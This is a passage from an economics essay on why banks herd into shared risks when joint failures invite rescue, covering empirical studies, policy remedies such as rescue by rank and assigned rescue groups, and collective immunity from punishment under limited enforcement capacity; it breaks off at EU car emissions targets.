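Comparisons between countries link safety nets to crises more directly. In a separate study, Hoggarth, Patricia Jackson and Erlend Nier found that safety nets make crises less damaging but more likely. Countries that promised in advance to protect all deposits without limit had crises most often. Countries with no scheme came next, and most of these introduced blanket guarantees once a crisis had started. Crises were least common where insurance was explicit but limited, especially if depositors had to bear part of any loss.

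The second group is the most interesting for this theory because its governments had promised nothing and paid anyway. If banks and depositors expected this, the lack of a formal promise did little to make them careful. Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache studied 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 and reached a more negative conclusion about explicit insurance. They found that it tended to make banking less stable, particularly where coverage was generous and institutions were weak. Both studies suggest that broad protection is risky, though governments may also choose it because their banks are already fragile. Neither study measured how similar the banks' loans were, so the extra crises could have come from banks taking more risk individually.

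### Why copying is hard to prove

Suppose two banks in the same town both start keeping less cash. The first may be copying the second, or the second may be copying the first. Or a new factory may have given both of them more good borrowers. Their accounts would look the same in all three cases. Economists call the problem of telling who influences whom the reflection problem, and events that affect every bank at once make it worse.

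In *Strategic Liquidity Mismatch and Financial Sector Stability* (2019), André Silva, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, got around this problem for the risk that a bank will run short of cash. He studied the gap between how soon a bank's lenders can ask for their money and how fast the bank can turn its assets into cash. His method relies on banks' groups of competitors overlapping only partly. Suppose bank B competes with both bank A and bank C, but A and C don't compete with each other. If something happens to C and B reacts, any later change at A has probably come through B. A's choices can't have caused what happened to C, and the factory in A's town has nothing to do with it.

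With this method, Silva found that banks respond to their competitors. It was mostly riskier banks that copied, and they did so only when competitors were taking more risk. The copying made individual banks more likely to default and the whole system less safe. In an early version of the study, *Strategic complementarity in banks' funding liquidity choices and financial stability*, he also found that large banks responded only to other large banks, while small banks responded to both large and small ones.

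Silva's finding that the copying is one-sided counts against learning as the main explanation, since a bank that copies its competitors because it thinks they are better informed should also follow them when they become more cautious. Copying by riskier banks fits the hope of a rescue, but Silva lists a further motive, which is that banks may judge their managers against those of rival banks. A manager who falls behind a reckless competitor in a good year may feel pressure to catch up, but a competitor that has become more careful creates no such pressure. The results therefore don't show whether banks copy because they hope for a rescue or because their managers worry about being outdone.

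Bonfim and Kim (2019), in *Liquidity Risk and Collective Moral Hazard*, also found strong signs that banks influenced each other's handling of liquidity risk in the years before the global financial crisis. They conclude that incentives to take risks together influence banks' choices. Farhi and Tirole's model predicts this kind of influence between banks, but the other motives for copying would also produce it.

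Banks can also end up with the same risks because they diversify. If ten banks that have each made one large loan to a different company share all ten loans equally, each bank is safer because it no longer depends on a single borrower, but all ten own identical portfolios. *Syndication, interconnectedness, and systemic risk* (2018) reports that the overlap between banks in the market for shared loans came mainly from diversification. Greater overlap was still associated with more risk to the whole system, mostly in recessions. A regulator therefore has reason to worry about overlap even when no bank is hoping for a rescue.

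### What banks charge for shared risk

Di Gong and Wolf Wagner avoided some of these problems by studying loan prices. Suppose a steelmaker and a drug company are equally likely to default. The steelmaker will probably default in a recession, when other borrowers are defaulting too, while whether the drug company defaults depends on a single clinical trial. A lender can protect itself against failed trials by lending to many drug companies, but lending to many companies doesn't protect it against a recession. It should therefore charge the steelmaker at least as much as the drug company. A bank that expects to be rescued in a bad recession has less to fear from lending to the steelmaker and might charge it less.

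Gong and Wagner (2015), in *Systemic risk-taking at banks*, examined 11,323 loans that American banks made to 4,192 listed companies between 1988 and 2011. They used each borrower's share price over the previous year to split its risk into aggregate risk, the share-price movement that follows the whole market, and idiosyncratic risk, the movement peculiar to the company. They then compared the loans' interest rates, allowing for the borrower's size and finances, the loan's terms and the bank's condition.

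Banks charged a company about 0.28 percentage points more if its idiosyncratic risk was one standard deviation higher, but about 0.04 points less if its aggregate risk was one standard deviation higher. On a $100 million loan, that discount is about $40,000 a year, while the average borrower in the sample paid just over $2 million a year on top of the benchmark rate. Gong and Wagner say the discount isn't economically significant.

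The discount understates the gap, however, because theory predicts a surcharge if there are no rescues. If banks had charged for aggregate risk at the same rate as for idiosyncratic risk, the riskier borrower would have paid about 0.09 points more instead of 0.04 points less. The shortfall is nearer 0.14 points. That is still small, but a bank that undercharges for one kind of risk on every loan may end up with a lot of that risk.

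The comparison with other lenders is the most persuasive part of the study. Finance companies, insurers and investment funds also make these loans, but they can't normally expect the government to save them. In 1,789 loans from these lenders, borrowers paid slightly more for aggregate risk than for idiosyncratic risk, as ordinary theory predicts. These lenders tend to have riskier customers, so Gong and Wagner also matched 1,549 of the loans with bank loans to similar companies, and the difference between banks and other lenders remained.

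Smaller banks gave larger discounts for aggregate risk, the reverse of what too big to fail would predict. Banks whose shares moved less closely with those of other banks also gave larger discounts. Gong and Wagner say this is because these banks had the most to gain from becoming more like the rest. One might instead expect the largest discounts from banks already bound to fail with the others in a recession, since they have little to lose from one more loan that would go bad in the same recession. In the abstract of a later version, Wagner and Gong again report that the underpricing was concentrated among banks that gained more from public guarantees, and they describe the implied guarantee as sizeable.

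Banks might have other reasons for treating aggregate risk differently from finance companies. Savers often move their money into banks when markets fall, so banks may have more cash than other lenders in a recession and be better able to bear losses. Banks may also accept a low interest rate from a company that buys other services from them. Matching similar borrowers doesn't remove these differences between the lenders. Gong and Wagner measured what banks charged for aggregate risk, but not how much more of it they held as a result, so the low price doesn't show that banks had similar portfolios.

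### Is there direct evidence now?

Acharya and Yorulmazer wrote in 2007 that no direct evidence linked regulators' leniency in joint failures to herding. At the time, they could draw only on studies of share prices, safety nets and the debt crisis. Some later writers have been less careful. Brown and Dinç, for example, cite that same paper for evidence suggesting that such herding exists.

The statement is no longer quite true. Gong and Wagner compared lenders that could expect a rescue with lenders that couldn't, and found that the two groups priced risk differently, as the theory predicts. But none of these studies followed banks through a change in rescue policy that affected only some of them. Such a study would be the most direct test, because if only the affected banks then became more alike, learning and managers' reputations would be poor explanations.

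The best evidence that regulators spare banks in groups comes from the largest banks in emerging markets, but the best evidence that banks act on this comes from American lenders. The "small" banks that gave the largest discounts had average assets of $15.9 billion, so they were bigger than the community banks that accounted for nearly all the American closures after 2008. Medium-sized American banks may therefore have been right to expect help, or they may have taken on shared risks for the sake of a rescue that their owners would never have received.

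## What could stop banks from herding?

In the two-bank example, a bank matches its rival because a joint rescue is worth 1.26 to its owners, while the chance to buy a failed rival is worth only 0.6. A remedy can make the joint rescue worth less, make buying a failed rival worth more, or penalize matching directly. It also has to stay in force during a crisis, because banks will ignore a measure they expect the authorities to drop as soon as it hurts.

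### A law against bailouts

Parliament could forbid rescues. Congress had a similar aim when it passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010. Plosser, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, wrote in *Reducing Financial Fragility by Ending Too Big to Fail* (2013) that one of the Act's highest priorities was that taxpayers should never again need to bail out a bank deemed too big to fail. If bankers believed the ban would hold, the 1.26 would fall to zero and they would go back to lending to different industries.

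But when two banks fail, a regulator gains 0.8 by rescuing them instead of liquidating them. The law would hold only if the authorities would lose more than that by breaking or amending it, and the gain from a rescue grows with the number of failed banks. Nobody expects policymakers to let most of the banks fail at once, and *Let the Worst One Fail* (Philippon and Wang, 2021) points out that after ten years of reform there was still no consensus that governments could close large banks in a crisis.

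A law that did prevent bailouts would also do some harm. Keister (2010), in *Bailouts and Financial Fragility*, treats using public money as the efficient response once a crisis has begun. Philippon and Wang agree that the ideal policy usually includes a rescue in the very worst cases, because it would be wasteful to make banks insure themselves fully against a rare catastrophe. *Bailouts and systemic insurance* (2014) describes how expected support can make banks more careful. A bank that checks its borrowers thoroughly may still fail because another bank has failed. If the state removes that danger, the bank has more to gain from checking.

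### Tougher terms for the owners

The state could instead take more of the owners' equity, but if it takes too much, they lose their reason to run the bank well. Even if it stays below that point, someone has to carry out the threat. *Capital Forbearance in the Bank Recovery and Resolution Game* (Martynova, Perotti and Suarez, 2022) studies banks that are already short of capital. The supervisor asks them to raise money from private investors. If a bank refuses, the supervisor can put in public capital on terms that dilute the owners, or it can forbear and hope the bank survives. Intervening is expensive and politically damaging straight away, while the harm from forbearance comes later.

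Suppose ten banks are short of capital. Raising it privately costs a bank's owners 1 and a public intervention costs them 2, but the supervisor has the staff and money to intervene at only three banks. If the other nine comply, a bank that refuses is certain to face intervention, so it complies too. If all ten refuse, each has only a 30% chance of intervention, and its expected cost of 0.6 is less than the cost of complying. Universal compliance and universal refusal can therefore both sustain themselves, and Martynova and colleagues call the second a "too-many-to-resolve" equilibrium.

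If the supervisor could intervene at six banks, the expected cost of refusing would be at least 1.2. All ten banks would comply, so the supervisor would not have to intervene at any of them. Martynova and colleagues likewise found that a weak supervisor can intervene at more banks than a strong one and still leave more banks short of capital.

Stress tests, in which supervisors estimate how banks would cope with a severe downturn, worked differently in America and Europe. In the American test of 2009, the Treasury was ready to buy shares in any bank that couldn't raise enough capital, but on harsh terms. The shares paid a 9% dividend, and the bank had to stop dividends on its other shares and accept limits on executives' pay. This encouraged banks to find private money. In 2010, European supervisors estimated that the banks that failed their test were short of €2.5 billion in capital, while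 market estimates suggested a shortfall of €300 billion. The Belgian-French bank Dexia reported a capital ratio above 10% in July 2011, three months before it collapsed.

This work concerns what banks do after making losses, not which loans they choose. It still matters for herding, because a supervisor would have to impose harsh terms when many banks are weak to discourage them from matching each other, and that is when a supervisor with limited capacity is least able to do so.

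### Rules that apply before a crisis

Chari and Kehoe's *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation* (2013) explains why a government may need to regulate in advance if nobody believes its promises. In their model, the possibility of bankruptcy gives managers an incentive to do their jobs well, so some costly bankruptcies are worth having. A government that could commit itself in advance would leave private contracts alone, but one that can't will buy up the debts of distressed firms and renegotiate their managers' contracts, which weakens the incentive.

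Chari and Kehoe would limit how much a firm can owe relative to its value. A firm worth 100 that owes 90 goes bankrupt if it loses more than 10, but one that owes 60 can lose 40. If the limit prevents enough bankruptcies, the government no longer gains by bailing firms out, so nobody has to rely on its resolve to refuse. Chari and Kehoe would make the limit tightest where bankruptcies would otherwise waste the most. The government would do better still if it could keep a promise not to interfere.

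**Minimum cash.** Farhi and Tirole make a similar case for liquidity rules. If banks had to hold enough cash to get through a crisis on their own, the central bank would gain nothing from cutting rates, whatever the banks had expected. In the earlier example from their model, such a rule reduces the amount banks invest from 100 to 75. It also protects banks only against running short of cash. Ten banks with plenty of cash can still become insolvent in the same bad harvest if they lend to the same farmers.

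**Charges for correlation.** A regulator could require more capital from banks whose risks overlap more with those of other banks, as Acharya's 2009 work implies. In the two-bank example, herding is worth about 0.106 to each bank, so a requirement that made herding cost slightly more than that would be enough to deter it. Unlike a ban on bailouts, the requirement would be in force before any bank got into trouble.

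The regulator would need a way to measure overlap. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* contains a simple one for assets whose values are independent of each other:

overlap between banks i and j = Σₖ qᵢₖ × qⱼₖ × σₖ².

Here qᵢₖ is the amount that bank i has invested in asset k, and σₖ² is the variance of the asset's value, a measure of how much it fluctuates. If farming and shipping are equally risky and the banks are the same size, two banks that lend only to farmers have the maximum overlap. A bank that lends only to farmers has no overlap with one that lends only to shipping companies. A bank that splits its lending equally between farming and shipping has half the maximum overlap with either kind of specialized bank.

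The formula is simple, but to apply it the regulator has to know what every bank holds, including its derivatives. The regulator could instead infer shared risk from market data. Acharya and three colleagues proposed one such measure, systemic expected shortfall, which estimates how much capital a bank would lack when the whole system is short of it. But Philippon and Wang report that in the same research, differences between banks' returns predicted how the banks would fare in the global financial crisis only after the end of 2006. The returns therefore gave no usable warning during the boom, when a charge would have been most useful.

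A charge can also be too high. *Too-Many-To-Fail and the Design of Bailout Regimes* (Wagner and Zeng, 2024) models two types of project, one of which earns more than the other. More banks should choose the higher-earning type, up to the point where the extra cost of joint failures cancels the extra return. A regulator who tried to eliminate all overlap would push banks out of the better projects.

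Jackson and Pernoud found that, among banks that owe each other money, limits on risky investment do the most good when the banks' risks are moderately correlated. When correlation is low, the other banks are probably healthy enough to survive one bank's default, and when it is very high, they are probably defaulting already. This result covers contagion but not the shortage of buyers when every bank fails at once, so it doesn't justify ignoring banks that are nearly identical.

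Jackson and Pernoud also found that treating identical banks differently can be best. Suppose each of ten banks can withstand three defaults by the others. If the regulator lets three invest freely and restricts the other seven, society gets the high returns from those three without risking a chain of defaults. A uniform rule would either give up those returns or allow that risk. They accept that unequal treatment might be hard to do legally, and suggest relying on small differences between banks, for example by setting a size threshold.

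### Money for the survivors

Public money can also make survival more rewarding. Suppose that nine of ten banks have failed and the tenth has 1.5 in cash. At a price of 0.8 each, it can buy 1.875 failed banks and gain 0.6 on each, or 1.125 in total. This is less than the 1.26 its owners could have had from a joint rescue, so a bank that foresaw this would have herded with the others. If the state lends the survivor another 0.8, it can buy one more bank and its gain rises to 1.725, which makes being different the better choice.

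The regulator has no reason to prefer a bailout. It lends 0.8 and gets it back immediately when the survivor pays for the extra bank, so it needs the same amount of public money that day as it would for a rescue. A banker runs the loans in both cases. Acharya and Yorulmazer made this argument in the 2008 version of their many-bank paper. As Jackson and Pernoud summarise it, money for survivors can be equivalent to a bailout ex post and is strictly better ex ante, because it encourages banks to differ.

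Enrico Perotti and Javier Suarez had earlier reached a similar conclusion about takeovers. According to Wagner and Zeng, Perotti and Suarez found that if the authorities promote takeovers of failing banks by solvent ones, a bank finds risk less attractive when other banks take more of it. A recent example of public help for a buyer is the loss-sharing agreement that First Citizens received when it bought much of Silicon Valley Bank, although the agreement was not meant to discourage herding.

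Lending to surviving banks so they can buy failed ones works only if some banks survive. If all ten fail, the regulator must again choose between bailout and liquidation. The remedy also assumes that buyers lack only cash. In Wagner and Zeng's model, each additional failed bank is worth less to its buyer, for example because the buyer's capacity is limited, and a loan doesn't change that. Governments might also struggle to explain why public money should go to the healthiest banks.

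### Letting the worst bank fail

Philippon and Wang accept that a government will always support the banking system in a crisis. They argue that this determines how much it spends but not which banks get the money, and that banks' incentives also depend on which banks get it.

Suppose three banks each need capital of 10 to serve their customers. A crisis leaves A with 7, B with 5 and C with 3, so together they are 15 short, and the government thinks it worth providing all 15. It could give each bank 5, or it could give two-thirds of the aid to the best performer, a third to the next and nothing to the last.

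| Bank | Capital after the crisis | Capital with equal aid | Capital with aid by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 12 | 17 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 3 |

If aid is given by rank, C closes and its owners lose their stake. A takes over C's customers and remaining capital, which brings A's capital to 20, enough for the business of two banks. The government spends 15 either way, so it has no reason to rescue C after all, as long as one bank can easily serve another's customers.

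If B had made safer loans and come through the crisis with 8, the banks would have needed only 12 in aid. With equal shares, B would have received 4 and ended with 12, a gain of 2. With aid by rank, B would have come first, received 8 and ended with 16, a gain of 6. All three banks have the same incentive to move up, so all of them become more careful, even though one must still come last.

In the general version, N banks share total aid of M. A bank that beats the median gets M/N + Δ, and one that falls below it gets M/N − Δ. Philippon and Wang prove that some value of Δ leads banks to choose exactly the right amount of caution, if the government can take enough from the banks below the median. Comparing banks with each other is essential, because Philippon and Wang showed in an earlier version of the paper that if each bank's aid could depend only on its own results, no credible scheme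 would stop banks from taking as much risk as possible.

Ranking banks differs from the closure rule that Kasa and Spiegel studied, under which a bank was safe if it stayed close enough to the industry average. In a ranking, some bank comes last even if all the banks are close together.

Ranking can also make matching other banks' loans less attractive. Suppose that each of three banks has 10 if its borrowers repay and nothing if their industry collapses. If all three lend to farmers and farming collapses, they share 30 in aid. Chance decides their ranking, so each expects 10. If one had lent to shipping companies instead, it would still have its 10 and would rank first. It would also get two-thirds of the aid, which would be 20 because only the other two had lost 10 each, and so would end up with 23.3. If shipping collapsed instead, this bank would rank last and have nothing, whereas it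 would have kept 10 if it had lent to farmers. The two collapses are equally likely, and the bank's total across them is 23.3 if it lends to shipping companies and 20 if it matches the others.

More generous governments can do better under this scheme because they can offer larger prizes. This differs from the usual view, as in Farhi and Tirole's model, that banks take more risk when the state can afford to save them. The scheme should also remove the stigma of accepting aid, since aid would go to the best performers and so be a sign of strength. In 2008, regulators had to force some of the healthier banks to take public capital because taking it looked like a sign of weakness.

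### Where a ranking breaks down

A shock that leaves all the banks equally weak is a serious problem. Philippon and Wang studied a two-bank case in which mergers are costly. If only one bank is weak, the government merges it into the healthy one, and the weak bank's owners get nothing. If both are weak, neither has capital to spare. Paying one to absorb the other is then always worse than rescuing the other directly, so a government that can raise money cheaply enough rescues both in full.

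The owners then have the same reason to prefer failing together as in Acharya and Yorulmazer's model. Real banks could act on this preference, but the banks in Philippon and Wang's model can't, because they choose how much risk to take but not how closely to match each other's investments. Wagner and Zeng make the related point that the ranking scheme was a remedy for ordinary risk-taking, not for correlated investment.

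Even when one bank is healthy, the outcome depends heavily on the cost of a merger. In the two-bank case, banks choose the right amount of caution if that cost is below a certain threshold. Just above the threshold, the government prefers a bailout, and the banks' caution drops to what it would be with no ranking. Cheap public money makes this worse by lowering the threshold.

Banks might also collude. Philippon and Wang discuss banks that manipulate their results or sabotage their rivals, and suggest smaller prizes as a correction, but they don't analyse agreements between banks. Suppose the three banks agree to neglect caution, so that each has nothing in a crisis and expects 10 in aid. A bank that secretly keeps capital of 3 comes first and gets 18 of the 27 in aid, for a total of 21. The agreement is therefore fragile, and the others would have trouble detecting a cheat, since a bank's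 results in good years are a poor guide to how it will do in a crisis. An agreement to share the prize afterwards would be more dangerous, because banks would have no reason to compete if the winner had to pass its extra aid on to the losers. Regulators would have to prohibit such contracts.

Three other features of real banks cause trouble:

- **Specialised banks.** If nobody else can serve a bank's customers, the government will want to save it even if it comes last. Philippon and Wang call such banks "too-specific-to-fail". The government can still make the contest work if it can keep a promise to reward the winner. This is easier than keeping a promise to punish the loser, because the winner will lobby for its reward. But the loser also gets more, so the rescue costs more.
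- **Banks of very different sizes.** A given prize means less to a large bank than to a small one. The government can adjust the ranking to compensate, but not if the gap is too wide.
- **Connected banks.** If aid to one bank flows on to its creditors, the cheapest way to help everyone is to save the most connected bank first, however badly it has done. That bank is then fully insured and takes as much risk as it can. To prevent this, the government must be able to earmark aid, for example by stopping the recipient from using it mainly to repay other banks.

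### Deciding in advance whose turn it is

Wagner and Zeng designed a scheme to prevent herding. As in the ten-bank example, the authorities rescue only some of the failed banks, and they don't care which, because the banks are identical. Their scheme uses this freedom to assign each bank to a group before it lends.

Suppose that lending to farmers pays better than lending to shipping companies, and that it would be best for seven of ten banks to lend to farmers and three to shipping companies. The regulator puts seven banks in a farming group and three in a shipping group. If farming collapses, the regulator rescues only members of the farming group. A shipping bank that had switched to farm loans would fail with the others but not be rescued, so switching can't increase its chance of rescue. The regulator rescues as many banks as it would have anyway, so it has no reason to abandon the plan.

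If the law doesn't let a regulator discriminate in this way, two separate regulators can produce the same effect, each concerned only with its own group of banks. When a shipping bank switches to farming and fails, its regulator sees a single failure among healthy banks and has no reason to rescue it, and the farming regulator isn't responsible for it. Wagner and Zeng see this as an argument for keeping national supervisors alongside the European Central Bank, and state regulators alongside federal ones. But each regulator ignores how its decisions affect the other's banks, so it may rescue the wrong number. Two regulators are better when bailouts are cheap, and one is better when the more profitable industry has only a small advantage.

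In the model, farming and shipping never collapse at the same time. A shock that hit both would lead to rescues in both groups of banks, so the assignment would not protect against risks that the two industries share.

### Not knowing whether a failure is isolated

When the first bank fails, the authorities may not know whether it is a single bad bank or the start of a crisis. Nosal and Ordonez (2016), in *Uncertainty as commitment*, argue that this uncertainty can discipline banks even if the government can't commit to anything. The government waits to learn more before it intervenes, and the worst performers bear the cost of the delay. If the authorities closed the first bank to fail and rescued all the later ones, for example, every bank would want to avoid being first. Banks therefore take less risk to avoid doing worse than their peers. Their earlier paper, *Confusion as Commitment*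 (2012), also argues that the delay makes it harder for banks to coordinate on risk.

This uncertainty is real, unlike the deliberate vagueness that Freixas defended. The government doesn't know what kind of trouble it is dealing with, and waiting is in its own interest.

Regulators can't easily use this as a policy, though. They have good reasons to learn about banks' condition as early as they can, and better information would shorten the delay. Waiting is also harmful if the failure turns out to be the start of a crisis. And if banks have matched each other so closely that they all fail in the same week, the authorities know at once that the problem is widespread. The delay should therefore discourage a bank from being riskier than its peers, but do less to discourage a group of banks from sharing one risk.

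### Which remedies would outlast a crisis?

| Remedy | What the authorities must do once banks have failed | Would they still want to? |
|---|---|---|
| Law against bailouts | Liquidate even when most banks fail | No, if a rescue is cheaper |
| Dilution beyond the owners' limit | Take so much that owners run the bank badly | No |
| Dilution within the limit | Intervene at every weak bank | Only if they have enough staff and money |
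| Limits on debt, minimum cash, charges for correlation | Nothing new, if the rules were strict enough | The rules reduce the need for a rescue |
| Money for survivors | Lend to healthy banks so they can buy failed ones | Yes, if some banks survive and lack only cash |
| Rescue by rank | Support the best banks and close the worst | Yes, if other banks can take over its customers cheaply |
| Rescue groups | Rescue only banks that kept to their group's industry | Yes, if the failed banks are interchangeable |
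| Delay under uncertainty | Wait until the cause is clear | Yes, until they know the crisis is general |

The rules in the fourth row need a different kind of commitment from the authorities, who must keep them in force through years when nothing goes wrong and banks complain about the cost. Congress's decision to relax capital requirements for community banks in 2018 shows that such rules may not last.

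Money for survivors and rescue by rank don't depend on promises the government will want to break, but both work best when some banks are still healthy. They can discourage a bank from joining a herd but can do little once every bank has joined and the shared risk has gone bad. The authorities still need rules on debt, cash and overlap for that case, even if they adopt every other remedy in the table.

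## Does the same logic protect many offenders from punishment?

Like a failing bank, a firm that has broken the law may be safer when many others are in the same position, though it needs the state to refrain from punishing it rather than to rescue it. If punishing one firm would be easy but punishing a whole industry would do serious damage, each firm has less to fear from breaking a rule that its competitors are breaking too. An offender has collective immunity from sanction if it escapes punishment only because many others committed the same offence.

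### What would have to be true

Suppose five companies maintain the scanners in a country's 100 hospitals. Each looks after 20 hospitals and has enough staff to take on five more. The law requires regular safety checks, and the regulator can ban any company that skips them.

| Companies banned | Hospitals that need a new company | Room at the remaining companies | Hospitals left without maintenance |
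|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| 3 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The regulator can ban any one company without leaving a single hospital stranded, but if it bans all five, every hospital is.

However, a company that has skipped its checks can still take on more hospitals, whereas a failed bank can't buy another bank. If all five companies offend, the regulator could ban one and let the other four replace it. The joint offence protects all five only if something prevents this. The law might require the regulator to treat them alike, or the offence might use up their spare staff. For example, if they all had to go back and do the skipped checks, none might have room for a banned company's hospitals.

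A bank also can't choose not to fail, so its owners compare failing alongside other banks with failing alone. But a company can avoid punishment altogether by obeying the law, so it gains from a joint offence only what the offence saves it.

Suppose there are only two companies, each earning 10. A company saves 1 by skipping its checks, and earns another 4 if the regulator bans its rival. If both skip their checks and the regulator spares them, each earns 11. But if only one skips them and is banned, the other earns 14. So a company would join its rival in skipping checks only if that saved more than 4.

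With more companies, this reward for obeying can disappear. If nine out of ten companies skip their checks and the regulator spares all nine, the tenth wins no customers by obeying and gives up what it would save by skipping its own checks. It does better to skip them too, just as a cautious bank among reckless ones did worse in Farhi and Tirole's model.

The argument about banks therefore carries over to offenders, whether they are car makers, accountants or AI developers, if five conditions hold:

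1. Punishing many offenders at once does more harm than the sum of punishing each one alone.
2. Substitute capacity is enough to replace one offender but not many.
3. The authority can't commit itself in advance to punishing them all anyway.
4. Firms can choose to act alike, which means that they can see or predict what the others will do.
5. A firm gains more from being spared with the others than from being the one left standing.

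The most obvious reason joint punishment can do extra harm is a lack of replacements, but there can be others. For example, a region might cope with one factory closing but not with six.

### Unwilling, unable or persuaded

When many firms break a rule and few of them suffer for it, the authority may have any of three reasons for holding back.

| Why the authority holds back | What would end the protection | Would it punish a lone offender? |
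|---|---|---|
| Punishing all the offenders would harm the public | Enough firms to replace them, or a penalty that leaves them open | Yes |
| It has too few staff to pursue them all | More staff, or a better way of using them | Yes |
| It has come to accept what everyone does | A change of mind or of leadership | No |

Only an authority that fears harming the public is in the same position as the regulator in Acharya and Yorulmazer's model. The supervisor in Martynova and colleagues' work instead lacks capacity.

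The three can be hard to tell apart from the outside. With twice as many staff, an authority that is short of inspectors would punish more firms, but one that fears the consequences of punishment would not. An authority that has come to accept the practice would leave a firm alone even if no other firm did it. This isn't strictly collective immunity, although the authority may have changed its mind because so many firms were doing it.

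### More offenders than inspectors

Economists who study crime have analyzed the staffing problem in some detail. Suppose that each of 100 firms can gain 1 by breaking a rule. The penalty is 5, but the authority can handle only ten cases a year and picks them at random from the offenders. If k firms break the rule, each faces an expected penalty of 5 × 10/k, or the full 5 if k is ten or fewer.

| Number of offenders | Chance of punishment | Expected penalty | Net gain from offending |
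|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 100% | 5 | −4 |
| 25 | 40% | 2 | −1 |
| 50 | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If everyone complies, a firm that offends alone is certain to lose 4, so everyone goes on complying. If everyone offends, a firm that starts to comply loses an expected 0.5, so everyone goes on offending. The tipping point is 50 offenders. Firms do better to comply below it and to offend above it.

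The work of the same ten inspectors can therefore result in either full compliance or none. If the authority could handle more than 20 cases, offending would be unprofitable even if all 100 firms did it, so the authority would have no cases to handle. But it needs the extra capacity only to move firms from no compliance to full compliance, and a government may be reluctant to pay for inspectors who will soon have nothing to do.

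Firms can gain safety in numbers without deliberately seeking it. In Tabarrok's (1997) model, the chance of punishment falls as total crime rises, but each criminal is too small to affect that chance and treats it as fixed. Each offence makes other offenders a little safer, though nobody commits it for that reason. A large firm might take its own effect on the chance of punishment into account, especially if it could persuade others to join it.

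Few firms know the true risk, so their beliefs about it also matter. Sah (1991), in *Social Osmosis and Patterns of Crime*, used such beliefs to explain why similar groups can have different crime rates. Earlier models usually assumed that everyone held the same fixed belief about the risk. In an earlier version of the paper, Sah (1990) assumed that people judge the risk mainly from their own experience and that of acquaintances. If all 100 firms in the example offend and a manager knows the heads of five others, there is nearly a 60% chance that none of the five has paid a penalty. The manager may conclude that the rule is not enforced, although ten firms a year are paying 5. Joel Schrag and Suzanne Scotchmer (1997) likewise modelled crime as self-reinforcing once it overloads enforcement.

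Mark Kleiman, who modelled these dynamics with Beau Kilmer in 2009, argued that authorities should concentrate their punishments instead of spreading them at random. *Insurance Fraud in Korea, Its Seriousness, and Policy Implications* describes his proposal, in which the authorities warn potential offenders, then respond quickly and heavily to the few who offend anyway. If enough of the others believe they would be treated the same way, offending falls past the tipping point and the authorities can keep it low with little further punishment.

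### Punishing in a known order

An authority can also concentrate its punishments by announcing an order. Suppose it numbers the 100 firms and promises to pursue offenders in that order. Firms 1 to 10 are certain to pay 5 if they offend, whatever the others do, so they comply. Firms 11 to 20 can work out that the first ten will comply, which leaves the authority able to pursue all of them if they offend, so they comply too. The same reasoning applies down to firm 100. No firm offends, even though the authority still has capacity for only ten cases.

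Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024), in *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, proved that taxpayers, too, may all pay or all refuse when the authority picks its targets at random, but will all pay when it follows a known order. In a companion paper, Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon (2022) describe crime and environmental protection as other areas where governments depend on limited enforcement capacity.

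The reasoning takes ten steps in this example, and laboratory experiments suggest that people rarely go beyond two or three. Kapon and his colleagues therefore propose that the authority threaten a small group first. Once its members have paid, the authority uses the same capacity to threaten the next group, so nobody has to predict what anyone else will do.

Some people also can't pay, however credible the threat, and they use up capacity. If a fifth of the 100 firms were unable to comply, the authority would expect to spend all ten of its cases by about the fiftieth firm. The firms further down could offend safely. The order therefore matters, and Kapon and colleagues rank taxpayers by

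(1 − q)D ÷ qλ,

where D is the tax owed, q is the probability that the taxpayer can't pay and λ is the capacity needed to collect by force. Someone who owes 100 and is 90% likely to be able to pay scores 900 if λ is 1. Someone who owes 300 but is only 50% likely to be able to pay scores 300. The smaller debtor comes first because the threat alone will probably be enough.

Kapon and colleagues tried this between April and September 2021 in Jesús María, a fairly prosperous district of Lima, with 13,432 people who were late in paying property taxes and charges. The district could send thousands of legal notices a month but seize money from only about 400 bank accounts. It treated half of these people in its usual way, threatening most of them at once and later seizing money mainly from those who owed most. In the other half, it gave the 400 highest-ranked people about six weeks to pay before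 it would seize their money. It promised the next 400 that it would act within 12 weeks, and told everyone else only that they might move up the ranking.

The district seized money about as often in both groups, 533 times with the ranking and 531 times without it. Over five months it collected 9.2% more from the ranked group, or 7.5% more after adjusting for a few large payments. It also sent that group about a third as many notices. The district then adopted a simpler version of the scheme.

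The trial supports concentrating threats, but it doesn't show that a ranking can restore compliance where nearly everyone offends, because Jesús María usually collects most of its taxes eventually. People in the lowest group also became slightly less likely to pay, perhaps because they realised the district was busy with others. Legal notices had about as much effect as a place in the top group, even though the district seldom followed them up. This suggests that taxpayers were not weighing the risks as carefully as the model assumes, though firms with lawyers might.

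The authority must also keep its promise. Jesús María had banned tax amnesties for the previous two years, which helped make its threats believable. If an authority regularly forgave everyone once enough people had stopped paying, even the first person on its list would have no reason to fear punishment.

This is why a known order doesn't solve the problem when punishment itself harms the public. In the example with 100 firms, the authority wants to punish as many offenders as it can, and the order only determines which ones. Suppose instead that all five scanner companies have skipped their checks and need their spare staff to catch up. Banning even the first company on a list would leave 20 hospitals without maintenance. If the regulator won't accept that, the first company needn't fear a ban as long as the others offend too. Ranking banks for rescue has the same weakness when all are equally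 short of capital.

If the spared companies can take on the banned company's hospitals, a list can work. The regulator can ban one company without doing too much harm, so the first on the list complies, then the second, and so on. The harm that punishment would do fully protects offenders only if their joint offence makes even the first punishment too harmful.

### Car makers and their 2025 targets

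European Union lawmakers eased a car emissions penalty for the whole industry. As the European Commission described the rules, average emissions from new cars had to be 15% lower in each year from 2025 to 2029 than in 2021. Each manufacturer has its own target derived from this one, and pays €95 per gram per kilometre of excess for each new vehicle registered. A company that sold a million cars and exceeded its target by five grams per kilometre would owe €475 million.

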